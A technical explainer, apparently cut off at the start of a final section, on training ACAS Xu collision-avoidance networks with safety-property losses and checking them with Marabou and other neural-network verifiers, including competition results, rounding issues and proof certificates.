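# Training ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with safety-property losses and checking them with Marabou and other verifiers

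## What are the ACAS Xu networks, and what must they satisfy?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of a nearby aircraft to advise its own aircraft either to carry on or to turn left or right, gently or hard. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a large lookup table, which a later project compressed into 45 small neural networks. A network that imitates a table can still give bad advice at points between the table's entries. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote down ten properties for the networks, φ1 to φ10, and built a verifier, a program that either proves a property for every input in a region, finds an input that breaks it, or stops without an answer. The networks broke some of the ten properties. Since then, several research groups have retrained such networks with the properties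 built into the training, then used a verifier to check whether the properties hold.

### The encounter and the advice

Picture two aircraft from above. The one carrying the system is the ownship, the other is the intruder, and five numbers describe the picture:

- ρ, the distance between them in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, counterclockwise from the ownship's nose, so that a positive θ puts the intruder on the left;
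- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, where 0 means that both fly the same way and π or −π that they fly in opposite directions;
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second.

Both angles are in radians and run from −π to π. The last two state variables are τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory, which the designers included to keep successive advice consistent.

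Each network scores five possible advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means that no turn is necessary. Weak left (WL) and weak right (WR) are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left (SL) and strong right (SR) are turns of 3.0 degrees per second. The published ACAS Xu networks advise the option with the lowest score, so "the COC score is not minimal" means "the network does not advise COC". Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) use the opposite convention in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* and pick the highest score.

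### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, model collision avoidance as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts step by step on imperfect measurements. Dynamic programming then computes a score for every action in every state. With seven state variables, the resulting table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Downsampling it by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each, which is still over 2 GB and too large for certified avionics. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues looked for something that would run on existing hardware, for which they thought 120 MB was a safe size.

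Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A single neural network of about 600,000 parameters needed 2.4 MB and differed in 2.02% of states, but it took fifty times as long as a table lookup. A faster design split the data by previous advisory (five values) and τ (nine values), with a separate small network trained on each of the 45 pieces. Only one network has to run for any given state, and the array was 3% faster than the table.

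The best and second-best advisories often have close scores, so a network can approximate every score well and still rank the advisories wrongly. Trained with ordinary squared error, the single large network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% with an asymmetric version of the loss, which penalises errors more heavily when they bring the best advisory's score and the other scores closer together. In ten million simulated encounters, the final array of small networks had a slightly lower rate of near mid-air collisions than the table (1.451 against 1.472 per ten thousand) but reversed its advice somewhat more often. These simulations are decent evidence of average behaviour, but they don't settle whether some particular input produces a dangerous advisory, which a verifier can check.

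The networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each, 300 in all. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each network has about 13,300 weights and biases, which is small by current standards. Julian and colleagues describe a slightly smaller design with 45 units a layer. Each network is named N(i,j), where i is the position of the previous advisory in the list COC, WL, WR, SL, SR, and j is the position of τ in the list 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. For example, N(2,3) is the network for a previous weak left and τ = 5. The lookup table is unpublished, so some experiments use HorizontalCAS, an open-source relative with a table that anyone can regenerate.

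### The ten properties

Each property specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the five scores. The definitions below come from Katz and colleagues. Where the table gives no bound for an input, that input may take any value in its range.

| Property | Plain meaning | Input region | Output condition | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the COC score stays under a threshold | ρ ≥ 55947.691; v_own ≥ 1145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score ≤ 1500 | All 45 |
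| φ2 | Same situation: COC is never the worst advice | As φ1 | COC is not the highest score | The 36 with i ≥ 2 |
| φ3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never COC | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC is not the lowest score | All but N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) |
| φ4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower: never COC | ρ and θ as φ3; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC is not the lowest score | As φ3 |
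| φ5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | SR is the lowest score | N(1,1) |
| φ6 | Intruder far enough away: COC | 12000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 | COC is the lowest score | N(1,1) |
| φ7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760; any θ and ψ; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 | Neither SL nor SR is the lowest score | N(1,9) |
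| φ8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: COC or weak left again | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds 600 to 1200 | WL or COC is the lowest score | N(2,9) |
| φ9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left instead | 2000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | SL is the lowest score | N(3,3) |
| φ10 | Intruder far away: COC | 36000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 | COC is the lowest score | N(4,5) |

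The plain meanings are broader than the regions the properties cover. φ10 covers only distant intruders that are fast, on the left, and flying almost exactly the opposite way, so a proof of φ10 doesn't apply to every distant intruder. φ3 is narrower still. The intruder is at most 1,800 feet ahead and the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so a collision is less than a second away. φ3 requires only that the network not advise COC there, which is a weak requirement.

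The regions also differ enormously in size. φ7 covers every input that N(1,9) can receive. Measured against the same input ranges, φ5 covers about six billionths of the space by volume. A million inputs drawn uniformly at random would most likely all miss it, so training on φ5 requires deliberately sampling its region.

Some of the odd-looking numbers come from scaling, because the networks use normalised inputs and outputs. CAISAR is a front end that passes one specification to several verifiers, and the specification file in its tutorial, *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, writes the distance bound of φ1 as 0.6 and the score threshold of 1500 as roughly 3.99. A retraining experiment that mixed up the original and normalised scales would enforce a different property.

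Most of the output conditions have one of two forms. The first requires a particular advisory to have the lowest score, and is a conjunction, a list of inequalities joined by "and". For example, φ5 requires SR ≤ COC and SR ≤ WL and SR ≤ WR and SR ≤ SL. φ6, φ9 and φ10 have the same form. The second requires that a particular advisory not have the most extreme score, and is a disjunction, joined by "or". φ3 holds if at least one of the other four scores is lower than COC. φ4 works the same way, and so does φ2 with "higher" in place of "lower". The difference matters for training. A network that breaks φ5 has a definite target, while one that breaks φ3 can be corrected by getting any of the other four scores below COC. φ3 treats these four corrections as equivalent, although some may produce much worse advice than others.

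Of the remaining three properties, φ1 is a single inequality, φ7 joins two "must not be lowest" conditions with "and", and φ8 joins two "must win" conditions with "or".

### What a verifier's answer means

Because the input region contains infinitely many inputs, a verifier can't test them one at a time. Instead, it negates the property's output condition and searches the region for an input that satisfies the negation. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that the search found such an input, which is a counterexample to the property. "Unsat" means that no such input exists, so the property holds throughout the region.

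Katz and colleagues use a running example small enough to work through by hand. The network has one input x and two ReLU units, which compute p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), and its output is y = p + q. This output is the absolute value of x, so their description of it as identical to the input is right only for x ≥ 0.

To check the property "for every x between −1 and 1, y stays below 1.5", the verifier searches for an x in that interval with y ≥ 1.5. It can start with bounds. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound doesn't rule out y ≥ 1.5, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown", even though the property is true. The bound is loose because it allows p and q to both equal 1, which can't happen for any single x.

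So the verifier splits into cases on the first unit. If x ≥ 0, then −x is not positive, so q is 0 and y = x is at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. If x ≤ 0, then p is 0 and y = −x is again at most 1, which is also a contradiction. Since neither case has a solution, the answer is unsat. If the limit is lowered to y ≥ 0.8, the verifier finds a solution in the first case, for instance x = 0.9, and the answer is sat.

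Negating a property turns a conjunction into a disjunction, and vice versa. The negation of φ3 is "COC is the lowest score", a conjunction of four inequalities that fits into one search. The negation of φ5 is "some other score is lower than SR", which needs four searches, one for each other score, and φ5 holds only if all four return unsat. φ6 needs eight searches because its θ range has two parts. According to CAISAR, Marabou does not accept disjunctive formulas, so CAISAR splits them itself and combines the partial answers.

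"Unknown" and a timeout both mean that the verifier gave no answer, so neither should count for or against the network. In CAISAR's own demonstration, with a ten-minute limit, Marabou timed out on φ1 for N(1,1), but another verifier, nnenum, proved it. In the annual competition for these tools, a proof or a counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation has to produce an input that breaks the property. This is reasonable because anyone can quickly check a counterexample by running it through the network, while an "unsat" result has no such quick check.

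### How Marabou searches

Marabou began as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex, the verifier from the 2017 paper. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which keeps Reluplex's overall plan but replaces much of its internals. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists Marabou among the entrants on the ACAS Xu benchmark, but it is not among the seven tools in the 2025 edition's table.

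The first step is to write the network and the negated property as constraints. Each ReLU becomes two variables, its values before and after negative values are set to zero. The 300 ReLU relations are the only hard part of an ACAS Xu query, because the other constraints (the weighted sums between layers, the input region, and the inequalities on the scores) are linear, and algorithms such as the simplex method handle linear constraints quickly.

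Marabou then tightens the bounds by propagating the input bounds through the constraints to limit how large or small each variable can be. If a ReLU's input can only be positive, the unit copies it, and if it can only be negative, the unit outputs zero. Either way the relation becomes linear, and Marabou removes it from the list. For the units that stay undecided, Marabou by default encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which gives tighter bounds than plain intervals. In the small network above, with x between −1 and 1, the upper line for p is (x + 1)/2 and the upper line for q is (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1 for every x, so Marabou would prove y < 1.5 without a case split, which the interval bound of 2 could not do.

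If bounds alone do not settle the query, Marabou searches for a solution. Reluplex did this by letting variables temporarily violate the ReLU relations and repairing them one by one. Today's default procedure, DeepSoI, adds up the amounts by which the current assignment violates the ReLU relations and tries to reduce the total to zero while keeping the linear constraints and straight-line enclosures in force. For the earlier query y ≥ 0.8, the assignment x = 0 and p = q = 0.5 satisfies the linear part, since y is then 1, but both units should be 0, so the total violation is 1. Changing the assignment to x = 0.9, p = 0.9 and q = 0 reduces the violation to zero. The assignment is now a run of the network, so Marabou returns sat.

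When Marabou cannot bring the total to zero, it splits. It picks the ReLU that it estimates has the largest effect on the total and considers two cases, one with the unit's input at or above zero and one with it at or below. In each case it tightens the bounds again, which often decides other units without further splits, as fixing p decided q above. Then it resumes the search and splits again if necessary. When a case leads to a contradiction, Marabou closes it and returns to the last open one. Once every case is closed, the answer is unsat. An optional parallel mode can also divide the input region into smaller boxes and share them among processors. This mode divides the work that way by default for networks with ten inputs or fewer, which includes the ACAS Xu networks.

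In the worst case this is infeasible, because 300 undecided units allow 2^300 combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. ACAS Xu was feasible because Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs before the tightened bounds fixed all the others. On the properties that Reluplex decided, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 (φ4) and 69 (φ8). Reluplex got no answer at all on only one property, φ7, whose region is the whole input space.

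## Which properties do the original networks satisfy, and how reliable are Marabou's answers?

To judge whether retraining improved a network, we need to know which properties it already satisfied. Published counts of violations differ slightly, partly because researchers checked the same property on different sets of networks and partly because the verifiers used in 2017 could not resolve some queries.

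### The results from 2017

Katz and colleagues checked each property only on the networks they had written it for, for a total of 171 queries. Reluplex proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The hours below cover the queries it decided.

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
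| φ2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| φ3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| φ4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| φ5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| φ6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| φ7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| φ8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| φ9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| φ10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

φ6 took 50 hours on one network, while φ3 took about 11 minutes per network. The size of the region probably explains much of this. φ6 lets the distance and both speeds vary over most of their range, and Reluplex needed 548,496 case splits to cover it. φ3 confines the intruder to a small patch straight ahead, and the average there was about 1,240 splits.

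The counterexample to φ8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected to fix it by retraining. They considered the 35 violations of φ2 acceptable rather than faults. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

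φ2 is also an odd target for a repair, because it concerns the worst option and the aircraft only ever follows the best one. Suppose a network scores COC at 9, WL at 3, WR at 5, SL at 7 and SR at 8. It advises weak left, and it breaks φ2 because COC has the highest score. Lowering the COC score to 7.5 satisfies φ2, since SR is now the highest, but the network still advises weak left. Retraining could therefore turn a violated φ2 into a proved one without changing a single piece of advice. Most of the known violations are violations of φ2, so this matters for any experiment that reports how many it removed.

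### Which networks fail

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, name the failing networks one by one. They used ERAN, a verifier that carries bounds forward through the network layer by layer, and they cut a region into smaller pieces when the bounds were too loose. For each piece that still failed, an optimisation program looked for a counterexample. They found 34 networks that break φ2:

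- after a weak left, all nine, N(2,1) to N(2,9);
- after a weak right, eight, all but N(3,3);
- after a strong left, eight, all but N(4,2);
- after a strong right, all nine, N(5,1) to N(5,9).

N(1,9) violates φ7, on which Reluplex had timed out, and N(2,9) violates φ8. No network was found to violate φ1, so the property also holds for the four networks on which Reluplex timed out in 2017.

In this list, 34 networks break φ2, and φ7 and φ8 add one repair case each, for a total of 36. These cases involve only 35 distinct networks because N(2,9) breaks both φ2 and φ8. Reluplex also found 36 counterexamples, but the match is a coincidence because it found 35 for φ2 and one for φ8, and left φ7 undecided.

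One real disagreement remains, over φ2. Reluplex proved the property on only one network, but Dong and colleagues report two networks that satisfy it, so the two teams reached opposite answers on at least one network. Katz and colleagues do not name the network that passed, so the two papers don't show which one is in dispute. Running Reluplex's counterexample through the disputed network would settle the disagreement.

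φ3 and φ4 have a different problem. Papers that check them on all 45 networks report three violations of each, although Katz and colleagues proved both on every network they checked. The three extra networks are N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), which the original definitions exclude. They apply when the previous advice was COC and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. Advising COC for an intruder straight ahead is reasonable if it will be well above or below for the next minute, and this is presumably why the definitions leave these networks out. A retraining experiment that "fixes" φ3 on N(1,7) would be teaching the network to turn for no reason.

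### Marabou's speed

In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) timed Marabou against other verifiers, including ReluVal and their own tool, NNV, on φ3 and φ4 for all 45 networks, using four cores of a desktop computer. NNV computes the set of outputs that a network can produce from a region of inputs. Its exact mode splits this set whenever a ReLU could be either active or inactive, while its approximate mode computes a larger set that contains the true one, without splitting. ReluVal bounds the outputs over a box of inputs and divides the box into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose.

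| Verifier | φ3: proved / violated / unknown | φ3: seconds | φ4: proved / violated / unknown | φ4: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 / 3 / 0 | 28,454 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 11,880 |
| Marabou | 42 / 3 / 0 | 19,466 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 42 / 3 / 0 | 111,880 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 42 / 3 / 0 | 416 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 27 |
| NNV, exact | 42 / 3 / 0 | 1,371 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 470 |
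| NNV, approximate | 29 / 0 / 16 | 52 | 32 / 0 / 13 | 19 |

(The text of the NNV paper explains "SAT" as safe and "UNSAT" as unsafe. That must be a slip, since it would make 42 of the 45 networks unsafe on properties that Reluplex had proved for 42.)

The verifiers that always reach an answer agree on the totals, which is good evidence that the 42 and the 3 are right. Marabou averaged about seven minutes a network on φ3 and three on φ4. It was roughly 1.4 times as fast as Reluplex, but ReluVal was 47 times faster than Marabou on φ3 and over 300 times faster on φ4. This is probably in part because the networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input box takes little compute, which favours ReluVal. Marabou's parallel divide-and-conquer mode was slower than plain Marabou on both properties. All the Marabou times come from a version older than Marabou 2.0, which has a newer search procedure,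 so they are weak evidence of how fast Marabou is today.

Marabou took between one and two hours to answer one φ3 query, so an experiment with a one-hour limit would have recorded that query as undecided. In divide-and-conquer mode, three φ3 queries ran for more than two hours, and one of those ran for more than ten.

### Does a timeout still say anything about the network?

ACAS Xu is now one of the older and smaller tests in the competition for these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds each. The organisers check φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks (180 instances) and φ5 to φ10 on one network each. They chose the limit so that the whole set fits into six hours, regardless of how hard any instance is.

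Marabou did not compete in 2025 or 2026, so the results don't show how many of the 186 it would solve. α,β-CROWN won both times. It computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. In the 2026 main track, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances across all benchmarks. Vibecheck came second and solved 3,108, while PyRAT came third on points and solved 2,679. In the 2025 main track, Kaulen and colleagues counted 2,575 solved instances for α,β-CROWN and 2,437 for the runner-up, NeuralSAT.

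The property holds in each of the first 28 ACAS Xu instances on the 2026 list. These are probably φ1 on the first 28 networks, since φ2, φ3 and φ4 are each violated by some of those networks. PyRAT's published run times for these instances are between 1.1 and 2.1 seconds, and Vibecheck's are at most 5.0 seconds. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours on the φ1 queries it could decide, but it ran on a different machine, so the difference in verifiers doesn't explain the whole gap. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that computes bounds and never splits, proved none of the 28 instances.

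Two newer benchmarks in the 2026 competition also build on ACAS Xu and contain queries that the older specification format can't express. α,β-CROWN answered all 100 of their instances. Of the 50 instances in the "isomorphic" benchmark, PyRAT answered 40 and Vibecheck 38, so the tools still differ in how many of the harder queries about networks of this kind they can answer.

The history of the ten properties suggests that a timeout is very weak evidence about whether a property holds. In 2017 Reluplex timed out on φ1 for four networks and on φ7 for one. φ1 turned out to hold on those four networks, but φ7 turned out to be false.

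A timeout can indicate how hard a network is to analyse, which is different from how well it behaves. For example, Relusplitter, a program that generates benchmark instances, turns a network into one that computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose state the verifier can't determine from bounds alone. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but proving it takes longer. Relusplitter's source material includes ACAS Xu instances. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter instances, and PyRAT solved 94.

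Retraining changes the weights, so it can also make a network easier or harder to analyse, even if the advice stays much the same. An "undecided" result on a 300-ReLU network is therefore best treated as missing data, and today it's usually worth running a faster verifier before drawing any conclusion. But the evidence on speed comes mostly from the original networks, so a leading tool might still fail to decide a property on a difficult retrained network.

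### Rounding errors

The proofs described so far concern exact numbers, but the programs that produced them compute with rounded ones. Reluplex used double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. It repeatedly rewrites a set of equations, and each rewriting adds a little error. After every 5,000 rewritings, Katz and colleagues therefore put the current values back into the original equations and measured how far off they were. If the total error exceeded one millionth, Reluplex returned to the original equations and rebuilt the current ones by a shorter route. Most experiments needed at most two such repairs. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are sound.

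Rounding also affects counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, some inputs violated a property on the machine that found them but not on the machine that checked them. The organisers scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as wrong (or as lacking a valid counterexample) rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, probably because near misses by one tool were now accepted as counterexamples and contradicted another tool's proofs.

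Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026 because a tolerance can make a true property false by slightly relaxing its limits. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the input region and break the property when the organisers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. The closest cases remain open because the organisers' run also involves rounding.

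Verifiers also give wrong answers for reasons other than rounding. In the 2026 tally for the whole main track, NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, nnenum had 58, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Vibecheck's clean record is rather striking because its developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months. nnenum proved φ1 in CAISAR's demonstration when Marabou timed out. Most of nnenum's 58 errors came from a sentence-classification benchmark, so they are weak grounds for doubting that proof, but they are a reason to check the result with a second verifier.

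### The disagreement on φ10

In 2025 the developers of CAISAR reported that Marabou and its Python interface gave different answers for φ10. This is more troubling than a disagreement between rival tools, because both routes are supposed to run the same query on the same verifier. Two possible causes are input scaling and arithmetic precision, which can affect the reliability of the answers to very different degrees.

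Scaling comes first because it can change the question completely. The networks expect normalised inputs. If one route passes φ10's lower bound of 36,000 feet unscaled and the other scales it, the first tests the network on inputs tens of thousands of times larger than any it was trained on, so the two answers would not be comparable.

There is a subtler version of this too. Normalising an input x means subtracting a mean m and dividing by a range r, and the first layer then multiplies by a weight w and adds a bias b. A front end can skip the separate step by merging it into the layer:

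w·(x − m)/r + b = (w/r)·x + (b − w·m/r)

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the new weight w/r and the new bias, so the merged network differs very slightly from the original. Its inputs also differ greatly in size, with distances in the tens of thousands and angles of at most about 3.14, which tends to make rounding errors worse.

Precision by itself has a smaller effect. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so representable values are about 0.004 feet apart near 36,000 feet and about 0.00000024 radians apart near π. φ10 covers a strip of intruder headings 0.01 radians wide, so rounding an edge of the strip moves it by roughly one part in 80,000 of the width. Rounding also introduces errors of a similar relative size in the weights and every intermediate result. These errors can change the answer only if a counterexample is right at the edge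 of the region, or if COC and the next-best advisory are almost tied somewhere inside it.

So precision alone could cause a disagreement only over a near tie, but scaling could hide a violation of any size. Other evidence supports φ10. Reluplex proved it for N(4,5), the only network φ10 applies to, and Dong and colleagues found no violation of it with ERAN. If either route through Marabou returns a counterexample, it can be tested by undoing any scaling, checking that the input lies in φ10's region, and running the original network on it in both precisions.

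### What a proof certificate adds

An "unsat" answer comes with no input to test. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proposed having the verifier produce a proof that a separate program could check, and Marabou 2.0 can do this. The proof records each case split in the search and, for each closed case, gives a short calculation showing that the case has no solution.

The arithmetic rests on Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If a set of them has no solution, you can always multiply each one by some non-negative number and add the results so that all the variables cancel and a false statement remains. These multipliers are the certificate, which can be checked using only multiplication and addition, though finding them may take a long search.

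The small network from the previous section, with p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x) and y = p + q, shows how this works for the query y ≥ 1.5 with x between −1 and 1. In the case x ≥ 0, the following must all be true:

- −y ≤ −1.5 (the negated property);
- y − p − q ≤ 0 (the output is at most p + q);
- p − x ≤ 0 (the first ReLU copies its input);
- q ≤ 0 (the second ReLU is off);
- x ≤ 1 (the input region).

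Adding these inequalities, each taken once, cancels every variable on the left and gives 0 ≤ −0.5, so this case is impossible. For x ≤ 0, the last three lines become p ≤ 0, q + x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 1, and the sum is again 0 ≤ −0.5. The two cases cover every x, so the property holds.

A checker has to confirm that the cases leave no gap, that each case uses the correct linear piece of each ReLU, and that each sum is a contradiction. Where the verifier used a ReLU to tighten a bound, the certificate has to justify that step too. The checker can do all this with exact fractions. Rounding error from the search then doesn't matter, because a bad multiplier will fail to produce a contradiction. However, the certificate can be large. If a proof of φ6 took as many splits as Reluplex needed, its certificate would contain over half a million closed cases.

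Certificates are not yet standard. The 2025 and 2026 competition organisers both describe requiring them as a longer-term goal, so the main evidence for the "unsat" results in those tables is that no other tool produced a valid counterexample.

A certificate also covers only the query that Marabou received. If a front end scaled the inputs wrongly, the certificate would be a valid proof about the wrong region. If the two routes had posed different queries on φ10, one could have returned a valid proof and the other a genuine counterexample, each correct for its own query. A certificate doesn't cover rounding when an aircraft's computer runs the network either, because the proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic.

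## How is an ACAS Xu safety property turned into a training loss?

Gradient descent trains these networks by changing each weight slightly in the direction that lowers a number called the loss. A verifier's "sat" or "unsat" can't guide these changes, because neither answer shows which ones would bring a violated property closer to holding. The loss must instead be zero when the property's output condition holds and grow as the network's scores move further from meeting it. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for computing such a loss from a logical formula. DL2 (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first built for neural networks.

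### From an inequality to a penalty

All ten output conditions are built from inequalities of the form a ≤ b. DL2 turns each one into the penalty max(0, a − b). For example, φ1 requires a COC score of at most 1500, so a score of 1520 gives a penalty of 20 and a score of 1400 gives none. While the penalty is positive, its derivative is 1 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b, so a training step lowers a and raises b. Once the inequality holds, both derivatives are zero, so the penalty no longer affects training at that input. Because the penalty doesn't require a margin, a later training step can easily break the inequality. Requiring a + m ≤ b for some small positive m would add a margin.

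DL2 adds the violations for "and" and multiplies them for "or". This works because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, while a product is zero as soon as one of them is. (The table of operators in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, by Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), has the two rules the other way round. That must be a slip, since "or" would then require every alternative to hold.)

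The main alternative keeps only the largest violation for "and" and only the smallest for "or". Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) use this min/max translation in *SpecRepair*, a tool that retrains a network on its counterexamples. Their function for φ2 is a margin, the highest of the other four scores minus the COC score. When the property fails, the margin is negative and the penalty is its absolute value.

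### φ2, an "or" property

φ2 requires that COC not have the highest score. Suppose that at some input a network scores COC at 5.0, WL at 4.2, WR at 4.6, SL at 3.9 and SR at 4.1. The property would hold if COC were no higher than at least one of the others, and it misses these four alternatives by 0.8, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.9. The min/max penalty is the smallest of these, 0.4. The DL2 penalty is 0.8 × 0.4 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.3168.

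Training lowers a score if the loss's derivative with respect to that score is positive, and raises it if the derivative is negative.

| Advisory | Score | Min/max derivative | DL2 derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 5.0 | 1 | 1.828 |
| WL | 4.2 | 0 | −0.396 |
| WR | 4.6 | −1 | −0.792 |
| SL | 3.9 | 0 | −0.288 |
| SR | 4.1 | 0 | −0.352 |

The min/max loss pushes only two scores, COC down and WR up, while DL2 pushes all five. Of the four alternatives, DL2 pushes WR the most, because each alternative's derivative is the product of the other three violations, and this product is largest for WR, the alternative closest to being satisfied.

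The size of a DL2 product is a poor guide to how close the property is to holding. Violations of 0.01, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 give a product of 0.0079, and four violations of 0.3 give almost the same product, 0.0081, but the first network is 0.01 away from satisfying φ2 and the second is 0.3 away. The product also depends heavily on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the min/max penalty by ten and the DL2 penalty by 10,000. The original ACAS Xu scores are a few hundred times larger than the normalised ones, so using them makes a four-way product more than a billion times larger.

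φ3 and φ4 have the same form with the signs reversed, since COC must not be the lowest score. Their loss raises COC and lowers the others, and both translations favour whichever alternative already has the lowest score. If training succeeds, that runner-up will probably become the new advice. The property accepts any of the four, so the correct turn has to come from the data.

### φ5, an "and" property

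φ5 requires that SR have the lowest score. Take scores of 2.0 for COC, 1.8 for WL, 1.5 for WR, 1.3 for SL and 1.6 for SR. SR is already below COC and WL, but it is 0.1 above WR and 0.3 above SL. DL2 gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and min/max gives 0.3.

COC and WL receive no gradient under either translation, because their inequalities hold. DL2 pushes WR and SL up with a derivative of −1 each and pushes SR down with a derivative of 2. Min/max acts only on SR and SL, so WR gets no correction until SL's violation has shrunk to match WR's. Suppose, as a simplification, that gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 updates the scores directly instead of the weights. One DL2 step moves SR to 1.4, WR to 1.6 and SL to 1.4, which brings the penalty to zero. One min/max step moves SR to 1.5 and SL to 1.4, which leaves a violation of 0.1 and requires a second step.

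Any rule for "and" that avoids these drawbacks must have another one, according to a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*. A rule cannot at once ignore repetition, give the same result however the conditions are grouped, and respond to an improvement in any one of them. DL2's sum does not ignore repetition. Writing SR ≤ SL twice in φ5 would raise the penalty from 0.4 to 0.7 without changing the property. Min/max does not respond to improvements in the conditions it discards.

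Flinkow and Capucci's team propose a smoothed maximum, (1/p)·log(e^(pa) + e^(pb)), which approaches the true maximum as p grows. With p = 10, applying it to the four differences in the φ5 example gives 0.313, close to the min/max value, and SL gets about 87% of the upward push and WR about 12%. The team trained image classifiers with this logic and checked them with Marabou. On handwritten digits, an average of 46% of the robustness checks passed, with a spread of 23 points, compared with at most 10.4% for DL2. The team did not try the logic on ACAS Xu. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) still describes it as unclear which logic is best for training.

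### Which inputs to penalise

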